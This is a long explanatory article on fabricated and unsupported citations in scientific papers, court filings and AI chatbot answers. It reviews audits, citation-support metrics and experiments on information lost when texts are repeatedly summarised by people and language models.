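The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. Yin and colleagues suspect that language models suggested many of these real references too. If so, the models are shifting credit on a much larger scale than the invented references alone would indicate. But inexperienced authors may also cite famous names because those are the ones they know.

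### Checking references one at a time

The second audit, a research letter in *The Lancet*, came from a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, whose test of 26 models appeared in the last section. It covered about 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the database record with the reference. If they did not match, it searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as fabricated if the title appeared in none of them, and as an error if the work existed under another identifier.

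This identified 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying for readers like the family doctor, who rely on reviews. But the rate is per paper, and reviews have longer reference lists, which may explain much of the difference.

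The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real works. The team did not measure how many invented references the system missed, as Practical Neurology notes. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, called the findings serious but said the letter gave too little detail about its methods. News coverage has already drifted slightly from the letter. The Retraction Watch article gives the total as 4,406, with two digits swapped, and CIDRAP calls the letter a systematic review.

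### Why one audit finds so many more

Timing explains part of the gap. The *Lancet* total includes 2023, when invented references were rare, while the 8,140 are from one month late in the rise. By the end of 2025, the *Lancet* audit was finding 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. It covered about 66,000 papers a month on average, so that rate gives roughly 340 invented references a month. The estimate of 8,140 is still about 24 times as high.

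The 10% sample does not explain the rest, because Yin and colleagues must have scaled their estimate up to the whole archive. The figure of 8,140 is 0.27% of about three million references, roughly ten times as many as the sample contains in an average month.

The audits probably differ most in which references they checked. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, the *Lancet* team checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the audit could detect it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier, either because a model made up a number that happened to exist or because software later attached the wrong one. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suspected that the excluded references contain the most blatant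 fakes, and found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching reference lists for works by "Doe J" and "Smith J".

It is possible to calculate how common invented references would have to be in the excluded group for both audits to be right. The *Lancet* rate for late 2025 is about 0.013% of the references checked. For the overall rate to reach 0.27%, the rate *x* among the excluded references must satisfy

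0.77 × 0.013% + 0.23 × *x* = 0.27%,

which gives *x* ≈ 1.1%. This is high but believable, given that references without identifiers are where invented works would normally end up.

The *Lancet* team can list every invented reference it counted, while Yin and colleagues can only estimate how many of the unmatched references are invented. Their method could also mistake other changes for invention. For example, a real work from 2025 has had less time to collect the three mentions it needs to avoid being counted as unmatched. To test the estimates, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from papers dating from the third quarter of 2025. In all four collections, the estimated share of inventions was within the margin of error of the students' results. That margin is about ten percentage points either way, far too small to explain a 24-fold gap.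 The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum, and the larger estimate is probably closer to the true number.

*Nature*'s news team obtained a third estimate with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. Naddaf and Quill report that the software screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn at random across all subjects from five large publishers. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 cited only real works and 13 remained unclear. If the same rate (65 in about 4,000, or 1.6%) applied to the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

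This rate is about seven times the *Lancet* audit's for the same year, although the mix of subjects differs. It is probably too low, because nobody checked the few hundred other publications that the software flagged as risky. Smaller publishers, which the sample left out, may have fewer resources for checking references.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference, as Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. People invented references before 2022, and software can corrupt real ones. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes references in which the authors, journal and page numbers were right but the title was badly wrong. The investigators contacted some of the researchers involved and found mostly technical causes, including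 faults in reference-management software.

The *Lancet* letter names paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as another possible cause. In one surgical journal, the same two people were the core coauthors of 11 papers in 2025 that contained 15 invented references, on subjects ranging from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. Paper mills can also use language models, so evidence of a paper mill doesn't rule out a language model. In another paper, on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were invented. The invented references fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors, which suggests that a language model generated them but doesn't prove it.

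The evidence for AI as the main cause of the overall rise is stronger. In the *Lancet* data, the increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely used chatbots would have started to appear in print. In Yin and colleagues' data, the steepest rise began at the same time in collections run by different organizations and processed with different software. Subtracting the earlier rate also removes ordinary human error, as long as people did not become more careless. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also tended to have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. The correlation alone would not show that AI was the cause, because authors who use AI carelessly may be careless in other ways. But it is hard to think of another change that could have produced the same rise in physics, biology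 and law at once.

### How invented references pass screening

Before a new paper appears on arXiv, moderators decide whether it belongs there, but they do not systematically check its references. Yin and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were evidently rejecting many of the worst papers for other reasons. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all invented references submitted to arXiv were posted.

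Journals seem to remove few of the invented references in papers they accept. Yin and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This estimate covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, and journals may stop many other invented references by rejecting whole manuscripts. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. One journal editor said she had rejected about a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in a single month because of fake references.

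Peer review at computer science conferences also misses many invented references. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked papers accepted at four leading conferences. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and at USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably invented. The study counted a real title with a substantially wrong author list as invented, which Yin and colleagues did not. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. Reviewers at these conferences are often experts on language models, so knowing about the problem is evidently not enough to prevent it. Reviewers assessing a paper's methods have little reason to look up every reference.

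Invented references are rarely corrected after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. Some were only weeks old when the audit ended in February 2026, and many publishers presumably did not know about the problem before then. The figure therefore reflects how seldom anyone notices an invented reference more than how publishers respond to complaints. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two invented references, so most give readers little reason for suspicion.

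### An invented article with 43 citations

An invented reference can also spread to other papers. In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher who edits a journal, came across a manuscript that credited him with a 2021 article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) explains that he had published in the journal cited and often wrote about these subjects. When he searched for the title, he found another reference that credited it to him and Nelli Piattoeva, his co-author on other work. This reference gave a different journal, year, volume and page numbers, but that article did not exist either.

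Tay had traced citations of this same non-existent article to papers dated before ChatGPT. When he examined it, Google Scholar listed 43 citations. He suspects that people made the earliest ones by misremembering a title or merging two real works, but he warns that the citing papers came from very poor sources and may carry false dates. Nobody has established who or what invented the article.

The 43 citations may not all be copies of one mistake. Someone who copies a reference usually keeps its page numbers, which is why repeated misprints were good evidence of copying. The two versions Williamson found share little more than the title and his name, which suggests at least one of them arose separately. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes a study of the case. The study argues that models combine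 real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Williamson's name and the words "governance" and "datafication" often occur together, so different models could produce the title without having seen it. In Topaz's biomedical test, models rarely reproduced an invented reference that had already appeared in print, so this title may be unusually easy for models to generate.

Each citation makes the article look more real. A careless author can cite Google Scholar's record, and a library's software may turn a reference into a catalogue page with an option to request a copy. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the article. It said the article existed and offered as evidence a web page that cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the article as fake, after finding a social media post that exposed it.

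Yin and colleagues' audit would probably miss this article too. They accepted any work with at least three citations in Google Scholar, because many real books and articles appear there only through citations. An invented work with 43 citations passes that test, so their totals are least likely to include the invented works that are cited most. They also found that references to works listed in Google Scholar only through citations have risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Some of these works are real, but the rise suggests that other invented works are also gathering citations.

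### Court filings

An invented case in a court filing is more likely to be caught, because the opposing side has a reason to look it up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions worldwide by the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put it at more than 2,000 by November 2026. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

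These figures count decisions in which a court noticed the problem, so the increase may partly reflect more watchful judges. They also include decisions about filings that misrepresented real cases. In one British entry, Charlotin lists one invented case and four misrepresented ones. Nobody has checked a random sample of filings on the scale of the scientific audits, so the share with invented cases is unknown.

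## Real sources that do not support the claim they are cited for

Some court filings in Charlotin's database cite real cases that do not say what the filings claim. Web search helps less with this error than with invented references. It gives a model real pages to cite, but the model can still cite a page for something that isn't on it.

### How a real page ends up behind the wrong sentence

Suppose the family doctor asks a chatbot with web search whether relvanol is safe for her patient with weak kidneys. The search returns the abstract of the trial, which does not mention kidneys. The model draws on both the retrieved text and what it learned in training, and nothing in the process separates them. Many trial reports state that patients with kidney disease tolerated a drug well, so the model may write the same about relvanol and cite the trial because it is the closest page it has. The link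 works, but the trial excluded patients with kidney disease.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) cites an estimate that systems with retrieval add up to 57% of their citations after producing the answer. A source added later may still support the sentence it is attached to.

A model can also misread the right page. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes an answer in which Gemini cited a White House page for the claim that tariffs against Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". The page presented the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

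### Two measures of support

Researchers usually report citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. The table shows both for a five-sentence answer about relvanol.

| Sentence | Cited sources | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Relvanol reduced falls in older patients. | Trial, review | Full, from both |
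| The trial lasted twelve weeks. | Trial | Full |
| The drug reduced falls by 30% and also reduced fractures. | Trial | First half only |
| It is safe for people with kidney disease. | Trial | None |
| Many older people are afraid of falling. | None | None |

Two of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 40%. Three of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 60%. A system that cites only when the support is clear can have high precision and low recall, because it leaves many sentences without a source. Some studies also score whole answers, and this answer would fail even if four of its five sentences had full support.

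Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang applied the two measures to four early AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). The engines, which are now outdated, averaged 51.5% recall and 74.5% precision.

### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 common medical questions. Its software, SourceCheckup, compared statements with their cited sources in about 58,000 pairs, and doctors' independent assessments backed up the results. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support from their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

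Those last two figures suggest that GPT-4o's errors cluster, with sound citations throughout many answers and several bad ones in others. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The actual figure was just over half, even though answers in the test averaged about ten pairs. A doctor who checks one citation therefore learns something about the rest of that answer, but little about the next one.

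### News answers

For the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, then rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant problem with sources in 31%.

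The 31% includes answers with no source, or with one that nobody could check, as well as answers with unsupported citations. Gemini accounts for much of it. Its rate was 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, an average of 18% for those three. 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link. It also often credited a broadcaster by name without linking to it, and the EBU thinks this may have been a reaction to the request to use that broadcaster's material.

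The raters worked for organisations whose reporting was at stake, and the EBU was campaigning for more control over how AI companies use that reporting. However, many of the examples are easy to verify. For example, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle for the statement that Francis was the first pope from Latin America. Yle's analysts called such references "ceremonial citations".

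The assistants may have been improving. In the BBC's answers alone, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The first round used paid versions of some assistants, so a choice of better products for the second round probably doesn't explain the drop. No repeat of the full study seems to have appeared since, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July 2026. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a series of chatbot tests. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that models were inconsistent in attributing claims to sources, but that finding doesn't show how often the sources supported the claims.

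### What search fixes and what it leaves

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of models with and without search. Its test has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a model playing the user asks two follow-up questions after each. The tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims. A judging model then looked up the sources, including full PDFs, and failed a claim if the reference was wrong or did not support the content.

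Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest failure rate, at 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode went from 53.8% without search to 38.2% with it. These averages include programming answers, in which the judge looked for non-existent software instead of checking citations. Leaving those out hardly changes the result for Opus with search (30.6%).

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of claims that failed on content among those whose reference was correct.

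| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported content | Unsupported despite a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

Search therefore reduced both errors, removing most of the wrong references but leaving much of the unsupported content. With GPT-5.2, about half of the claims with a correct reference still lacked support. One such claim was that a set of test questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but the cited paper emphasised that the answers should not change over time.

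According to Fan and colleagues, many of these failures occurred because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they cited papers without seeing the full text. Claude also cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which may explain part of the gap between their scores. Encyclopedia pages are easier to read and summarise but further from the primary source, so Claude's better score does not mean its readers got closer to the original research.

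Fan and colleagues chose questions that models find hard, and half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, so the rates are too high to apply to everyday questions. Newer models have also replaced both models tested. In the three fields with citations, results were worse in long conversations, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later.

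Deep research agents also cite a large number of links. Rao and colleagues audited the links from two such agents and found that Google's gave 113 per question. They tested whether the links worked, but not whether the pages supported the report. An agent that reads whole pages may cite them more accurately than a chatbot that reads only search snippets. But if even one link in ten failed to support its sentence, a report with 113 links would contain about 11 bad ones, and a reader would not know which.

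### Partial support and model judges

The third sentence in the relvanol example is half right, and researchers disagree about how to count such cases. *MedCite* (2025), a study of medical citations, used two sets of instructions for its judging model. One allowed only "fully supported" or "not fully supported", while the other added a category for partial support. Counting partial support as a pass raises the example answer's recall from 40% to 60% and its precision from 60% to 80%.

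The strict rule makes sense for readers who cannot see which half of a sentence the source supports. But long sentences are more likely to fail it, and it can reject a citation that was meant to cover only part of a sentence. Fan and colleagues avoid much of the problem by splitting answers into single claims before judging them, so the sentence about falls and fractures becomes one supported claim and one unsupported claim. This seems the fairest method, although the result depends on how the software splits the text.

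Researchers use models as judges because human checking is slow. Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to extract and check some 120 claims for *HalluHard*. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of decisions about content, and the judging model matched their consensus on 87.9%. An older judging model that used only search snippets matched it on 81.8%, since snippets can miss a supporting passage deep in the document.

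An agreement rate of 87.9% is good enough to rank systems that are far apart, but any single figure could be off by a lot. The 29.5% for Opus with search would really be about 17% if every disagreement was a false alarm, or about 42% if every disagreement was a missed error. The true figure is probably nearer the middle, since some mistakes will cancel out.

### Comparison with human citations

These rates look worse than the 16.9% quotation error rate that Baethge and Jergas found in medical papers. The closest equivalent in *HalluHard* is the last column of the table above, since the human studies also start from real sources. Both methods count small inaccuracies as errors, but human checkers also grade how serious an error is, while the model judge gives only a pass or a fail. The texts differ even more, because authors spend months on a paper and choose what to claim in it, whereas the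 models had to answer difficult questions at once.

Human error rates also vary so much between studies that 24% would not be unusual for a set of medical papers, though 49% would be. The models of late 2025 probably cited less accurately than published authors, but nobody can say by how much until the same checkers apply the same rules to people and models answering the same questions.

### Supported claims that are still wrong

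A source can fully support a claim that is false or not useful. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. In the EBU study, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. A judge that compared only the sentence with the article could easily mark the claim as supported.

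The doctor's original answer about relvanol has the same weakness. The review says that relvanol reduces falls in older people, so a chatbot that repeats this and cites the review gets a perfect score for support. But the review had already left out the detail about hip surgery, and neither measure detects that omission. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore scores the credibility of the sources separately from how well they support the answer. A credibility score would catch a bad website, but probably not a respectable review that had left out a detail.

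### How citations affect a model's judgment

Citations written by others can also mislead models. Khurana and colleagues showed seven models about 110,000 true and false statements on general knowledge, science, medicine and law, with no citation, a real one or an invented one. Each citation gave only an author, a journal or other venue, and a year. Averaged over true and false statements, adding either kind of citation made all seven models wrong more often.

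Error rates rose most when a true statement carried an invented citation. GPT 5.4 mini was wrong about 17.6% of true statements without a citation and 37.3% with an invented one. Across the models, the increase ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations also raised the error rate on true statements for six of the seven models. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference.

Khurana and colleagues interpret this as deference to authority, but their results on false statements don't fit that explanation well. With invented citations, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini made fewer errors on false statements but more on true ones, apparently because they became more likely to reject any statement. In three other models, invented citations increased errors on both. Khurana and colleagues also state that every model did worst on true statements with invented citations,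 but their own figures contradict this. Gemma 3 4B was wrong about 24.1% of those statements, compared with 42.2% of false statements with no citation.

Even the real citations were often irrelevant. Half of all citations came from a different field than the statement, and all the real ones for general knowledge came from other subjects. The models had no source text to check, so an odd attribution, rather than the fact itself, may have led some to reject the statement. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what may happen when a model reads a page whose citations do not fit its claims. It gives no reason to remove relevant sources from a model's input.

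## What is lost when summaries are made from summaries

The chatbot's answer about relvanol is three steps away from the trial report, with the abstract and the review in between. A health website might summarise the answer next. In a chain like this, only the first writer has seen the full report. A single summary already tends to broaden a finding, and each later writer may drop or change something without the report to check it against.

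### Why a lost detail stays lost

Someone working only from the relvanol abstract could at best guess that the trial excluded patients with kidney problems, because the abstract leaves this out. They would make the same guess about a trial that had admitted such patients, so a reader can't use the guess to tell whether this trial did.

Information theory has a general statement of this, the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be the source, *S*₁ a summary of it and *S*₂ a text written from *S*₁ alone. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *S*) measures how much reading *S* reduces a person's uncertainty about *X*. Then

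*I*(*X*; *S*₂) ≤ *I*(*X*; *S*₁).

A text written only from a summary cannot carry more information about the source than that summary does. Each later step can likewise keep or lose information about the source, but not add any. As Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConCise*, this argument assumes that no later step retrieves the same facts again. A chatbot that opens the trial report, for example, can put the kidney exclusion back.

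*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies the inequality to answers to future questions. Whoever writes a summary doesn't know what readers will ask, and tends to keep what is prominent. Later questions often depend on less prominent details, such as exact values, units, negations and rejected options. For example, the kidney exclusion in the relvanol trial matters for the doctor's patient, though most readers have no use for it.

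The inequality does not show how fast information is lost. *MaxIM* (2026), which concerns AI systems that keep updating one summary, proves that under certain assumptions, *t* steps lose at most *tε* bits of the relevant information if no single step loses more than *ε* bits. The paper also shows that the loss can be zero when the summary has room for all the relevant information.

If each remaining fact has a 90% chance of surviving each round of summarizing, the expected share left after *n* rounds is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% after five rounds, 12% after 20 and 0.003% after 100. This rough calculation assumes that every fact is equally likely to be lost and that the text never stabilizes, and neither assumption holds up well in experiments.

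### People shortening medical abstracts

Chains of this kind existed long before language models, but they are hard to study outside experiments. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, describe a 2006 trial which found that eating less fat and more fruit, vegetables and grains had little effect on certain diseases in women aged 50 to 79. Press releases and news stories turned this into the claim that food has little to do with health. It is hard to tell whether a given journalist misread the trial or copied another journalist who had. Short articles also lose detail simply because they are short.

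To separate these causes, the three researchers had crowd workers shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. One worker cut an abstract to 1,000 characters, a second cut that summary to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and finally 64 characters, or about ten words. Each abstract went through eight of these chains. Other workers wrote control summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstract. Both kinds of 64-character summary lose whatever doesn't fit in 64 characters, but the one at the end of a chain also loses whatever went wrong at the earlier steps, so the difference between them is the effect of repetition.

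The chains preserved fewer facts in full than the controls did, and the loss was greatest for the study's conclusion. Summaries from the chains stated it correctly about 25 percentage points less often than controls of the same length. The facts that remained were also less useful. Of those still complete at 64 characters, conclusions made up 4% in the chains and 13% in the controls, while details about the participants made up 29% in the chains and 14% in the controls.

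This is surprising, because the instructions told workers to convey the most important information. It probably happens because a conclusion depends on several details at once. A worker can copy a sample size without understanding it, but to restate a conclusion correctly they have to see how the details fit together. One of the abstracts reported that coffee drinkers died at a higher rate, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other differences. In one chain, this finding became harder to follow with each cut, and the last summary contradicted the paper.

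Two other results fit this explanation. Even when a summary in a chain still contained the conclusion, the next worker was less likely to keep it than a worker who had the abstract. Expertise also seems to help mainly when people can see the source. Among workers who had the abstract, those who scored high on a quiz about the topic lost significantly fewer facts than those who scored low, but in the chains there was no significant difference.

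A good summary can be easier to work from than an abstract full of jargon. Workers who started from the best summary of the previous round preserved most kinds of facts at least as well as the controls did, but they preserved the conclusion less well. The researchers also identified the best summaries afterwards, by counting facts, which people in a real chain can't do.

### A hundred steps with a language model

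Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 facts in it. They gave the model the article and told it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains.

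On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts (34%) remained at the end, far more than the 90% calculation predicts. A different constant rate doesn't fit either. If 98.9% of facts survived each step, 34% would remain after 100 steps, but 81% would remain after 20. In the experiment, about two-thirds of the facts were gone by step 20, and the number remaining then levelled off. Evidently some facts are more fragile than others and are lost first. The article had also shrunk to about 50 words by the end, so a model picking out the important parts had little left to cut.

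The city's name survived in every chain. Dates and the result of the council's vote survived in about a third. Hedges, quotations, durations and most percentages disappeared quickly, with half-lives of one to three steps, so a chain of realistic length is long enough to lose them. One of the hedges was a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase". When the researchers asked the model at the end to present the text to a human reader, the average number of facts rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. This is expected from the inequality, since the model had no other source.

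To track certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara ran a second experiment with ten versions of a short text they wrote on artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very hesitant to absurdly sure. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. Hesitant texts gained up to 1.8 points and assertive ones lost up to 2.6. Single summaries drop hedges, but repetition doesn't keep raising confidence. It moves texts toward the middle, which makes a cautious research finding sound more certain. After 100 steps, a reader can barely tell from the wording how sure the original author was.

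Repeated summarizing also removed disagreement. One text set out three views on data privacy, and its final versions kept an average of 0.9 of them. The original also acknowledged that every approach had drawbacks, but only 59% of the final versions did.

These results come from one model with one instruction, and that instruction encourages omission. The texts were short and artificial, and a claim about relvanol is unlikely to pass through 100 models in a row. The order in which details disappeared is probably a better guide to real chains of summaries than the 34% figure.

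### What readers make of the result

Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave people either an original text or a version that had been through 100 steps, with about 200 participants for each kind of text. On four factual questions about a library article, readers of the original averaged 81% correct, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Most of the latter still knew the project's cost and the share of residents who supported it, but only 2% knew how many jobs it would create, and 1% could name the councilman who had voted against it. These readers seemed to notice that something was missing, since they rated the article's sufficiency at 2.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for the original.

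Relaying raised the average trust rating of the sweetener texts, from 3.6 to 4.3 for a hesitant text and from 3.2 to 4.4 for an assertive one. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relayed text can look more authoritative while it informs people less. But they measured recall on the news article and trust on the sweetener texts, so they did not show both effects for the same text. The sweetener originals were also deliberately hesitant or overconfident, so readers may have just preferred a normal tone. Relaying made a text with four arguments about a controversial campus speaker seem less balanced. Readers' agreement that it presented both sides fairly fell from 6.5 to 4.5 out of 7. The drop in recall is better supported than the gain in trust, which may not extend to texts that were well written to begin with.

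### When repetition does little harm

A chain of models need not lose much if none of them has to shorten the text. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had models pass on work briefs containing 12 facts for six steps and told them to reissue the complete brief each time. DeepSeek-v4-flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts to the end in all five formats. It kept all of them when it wrote ordinary prose and was told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, kept between 61% and 82%.

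Most of DeepSeek's small loss came at the first step, when it converted the brief into the required format. Zeng contrasts this with a study of delegated tasks in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that chains collapse when each stage has to transform the content. Every stage of a summary chain transforms the content by definition. The briefs were also synthetic and dense with facts, so it was unusually clear what to keep.

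A model that copies faithfully also copies mistakes. In chains run with the small model, Zeng replaced a correct name with a false one after the third step. The false name survived the remaining three steps in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the true name survived in unaltered chains. The change did no detectable damage to the neighbouring facts. Misprints in human reference lists spread in much the same way.

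Translation is a harder test because every word has to change. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had open models with seven to nine billion parameters translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Translating through Thai did much more damage than translating through French, German or Dutch. When two models took turns and each round passed through both French and Thai, only about 6% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds.

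One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten translations into Thai and back, it was about a bus that had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock. The number 50,000 remained throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, so a test that only checked whether figures survived would have counted this as a success.

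Mohamed and colleagues also found ways to limit the damage. When they set the temperature close to zero, which makes the model's word choices nearly predictable, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. Prompts that forbade additions and omissions helped too. The researchers still consider some distortion unavoidable. That may be true of small models that translate, but it does not fit Zeng's results with a stronger model and an easier task. In a further test, the models only had to rephrase English text, and accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds, so the levelling off with Gemini is not a general rule.

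### Writing each summary from the record

When a chain of writers has to shorten a text, it may matter whether each writer sees the original material or only the previous summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text-based games, or "worlds", whose rules the player has to discover. In one world, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must work out which settings and order of moves light up a row of marks. Each attempt, or "life", is scored from 0 to 5.

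All the rules of any world fit in a summary of at most 300 characters. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with such a note from the designer, and in 0.6% without one. A failure in the main experiment therefore means that the models' own notes did not contain the rules, even though they would have fit.

Liu compared four ways of getting through eight lives. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score over the last four lives, on the ten worlds where its chains of notes did worst compared with a single player.

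| Arrangement | What the next player receives | What the writer of the note sees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of notes | 300-character note | Previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Notes from the record | 300-character note | Record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| Full record | Record of every life so far | No note | 4.29 |
| One player throughout | Its own memory | No note | 4.24 |

The gap between the single player and the chain of notes is 2.59 points, and it splits into three parts:

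4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82.

The loss has three possible sources: changing players, compressing the record once, and compressing it repeatedly. Changing players has an effect close to zero. Writing each note from the full record removed the loss from repeated compression, which was 70% of the total. For GPT-6 Astra, on its own ten worst worlds, this removed 82% of the loss. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra regained only 40%, apparently because it was also worse at summarising a full record.

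Choosing the worst worlds probably overstates the benefit of this remedy a little, since some chains there will have done badly by chance. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol still regained 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost, or 61%.

A rule that GPT-6.1 Sol had right in one note was also right in the next 89% of the time, almost exactly the survival rate in the simple calculation above. But a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time, although each player had a new life to learn from. If those two rates applied to every rule, gains and losses would balance when the notes contained 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11) = 56% of the rules. The real chains levelled off at about 50%.

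Liu says rules are missing because some take several lives to work out. Each player sees one piece of evidence, does not recognise its importance and leaves it out, so nobody ever has all the pieces. The same could happen to a review that an agent updates as new trials appear. Suppose five relvanol trials each find a few more cases of dizziness on the drug than on placebo, too few to mean anything alone. An agent that adds one trial at a time to its last summary would probably omit the dizziness every time, while an agent that reopened all five reports could add up the cases.

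Changing the writers' instructions had little effect. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 when asked to revise the inherited note and 1.57 when asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Instructions worked in Zeng's experiment because every writer had all the facts, but the writers in Liu's worlds lacked evidence that no instruction could supply. Longer notes did help, and with 1,500 characters the chain of notes scored 3.83, presumably because there was room to pass on raw observations as well as conclusions.

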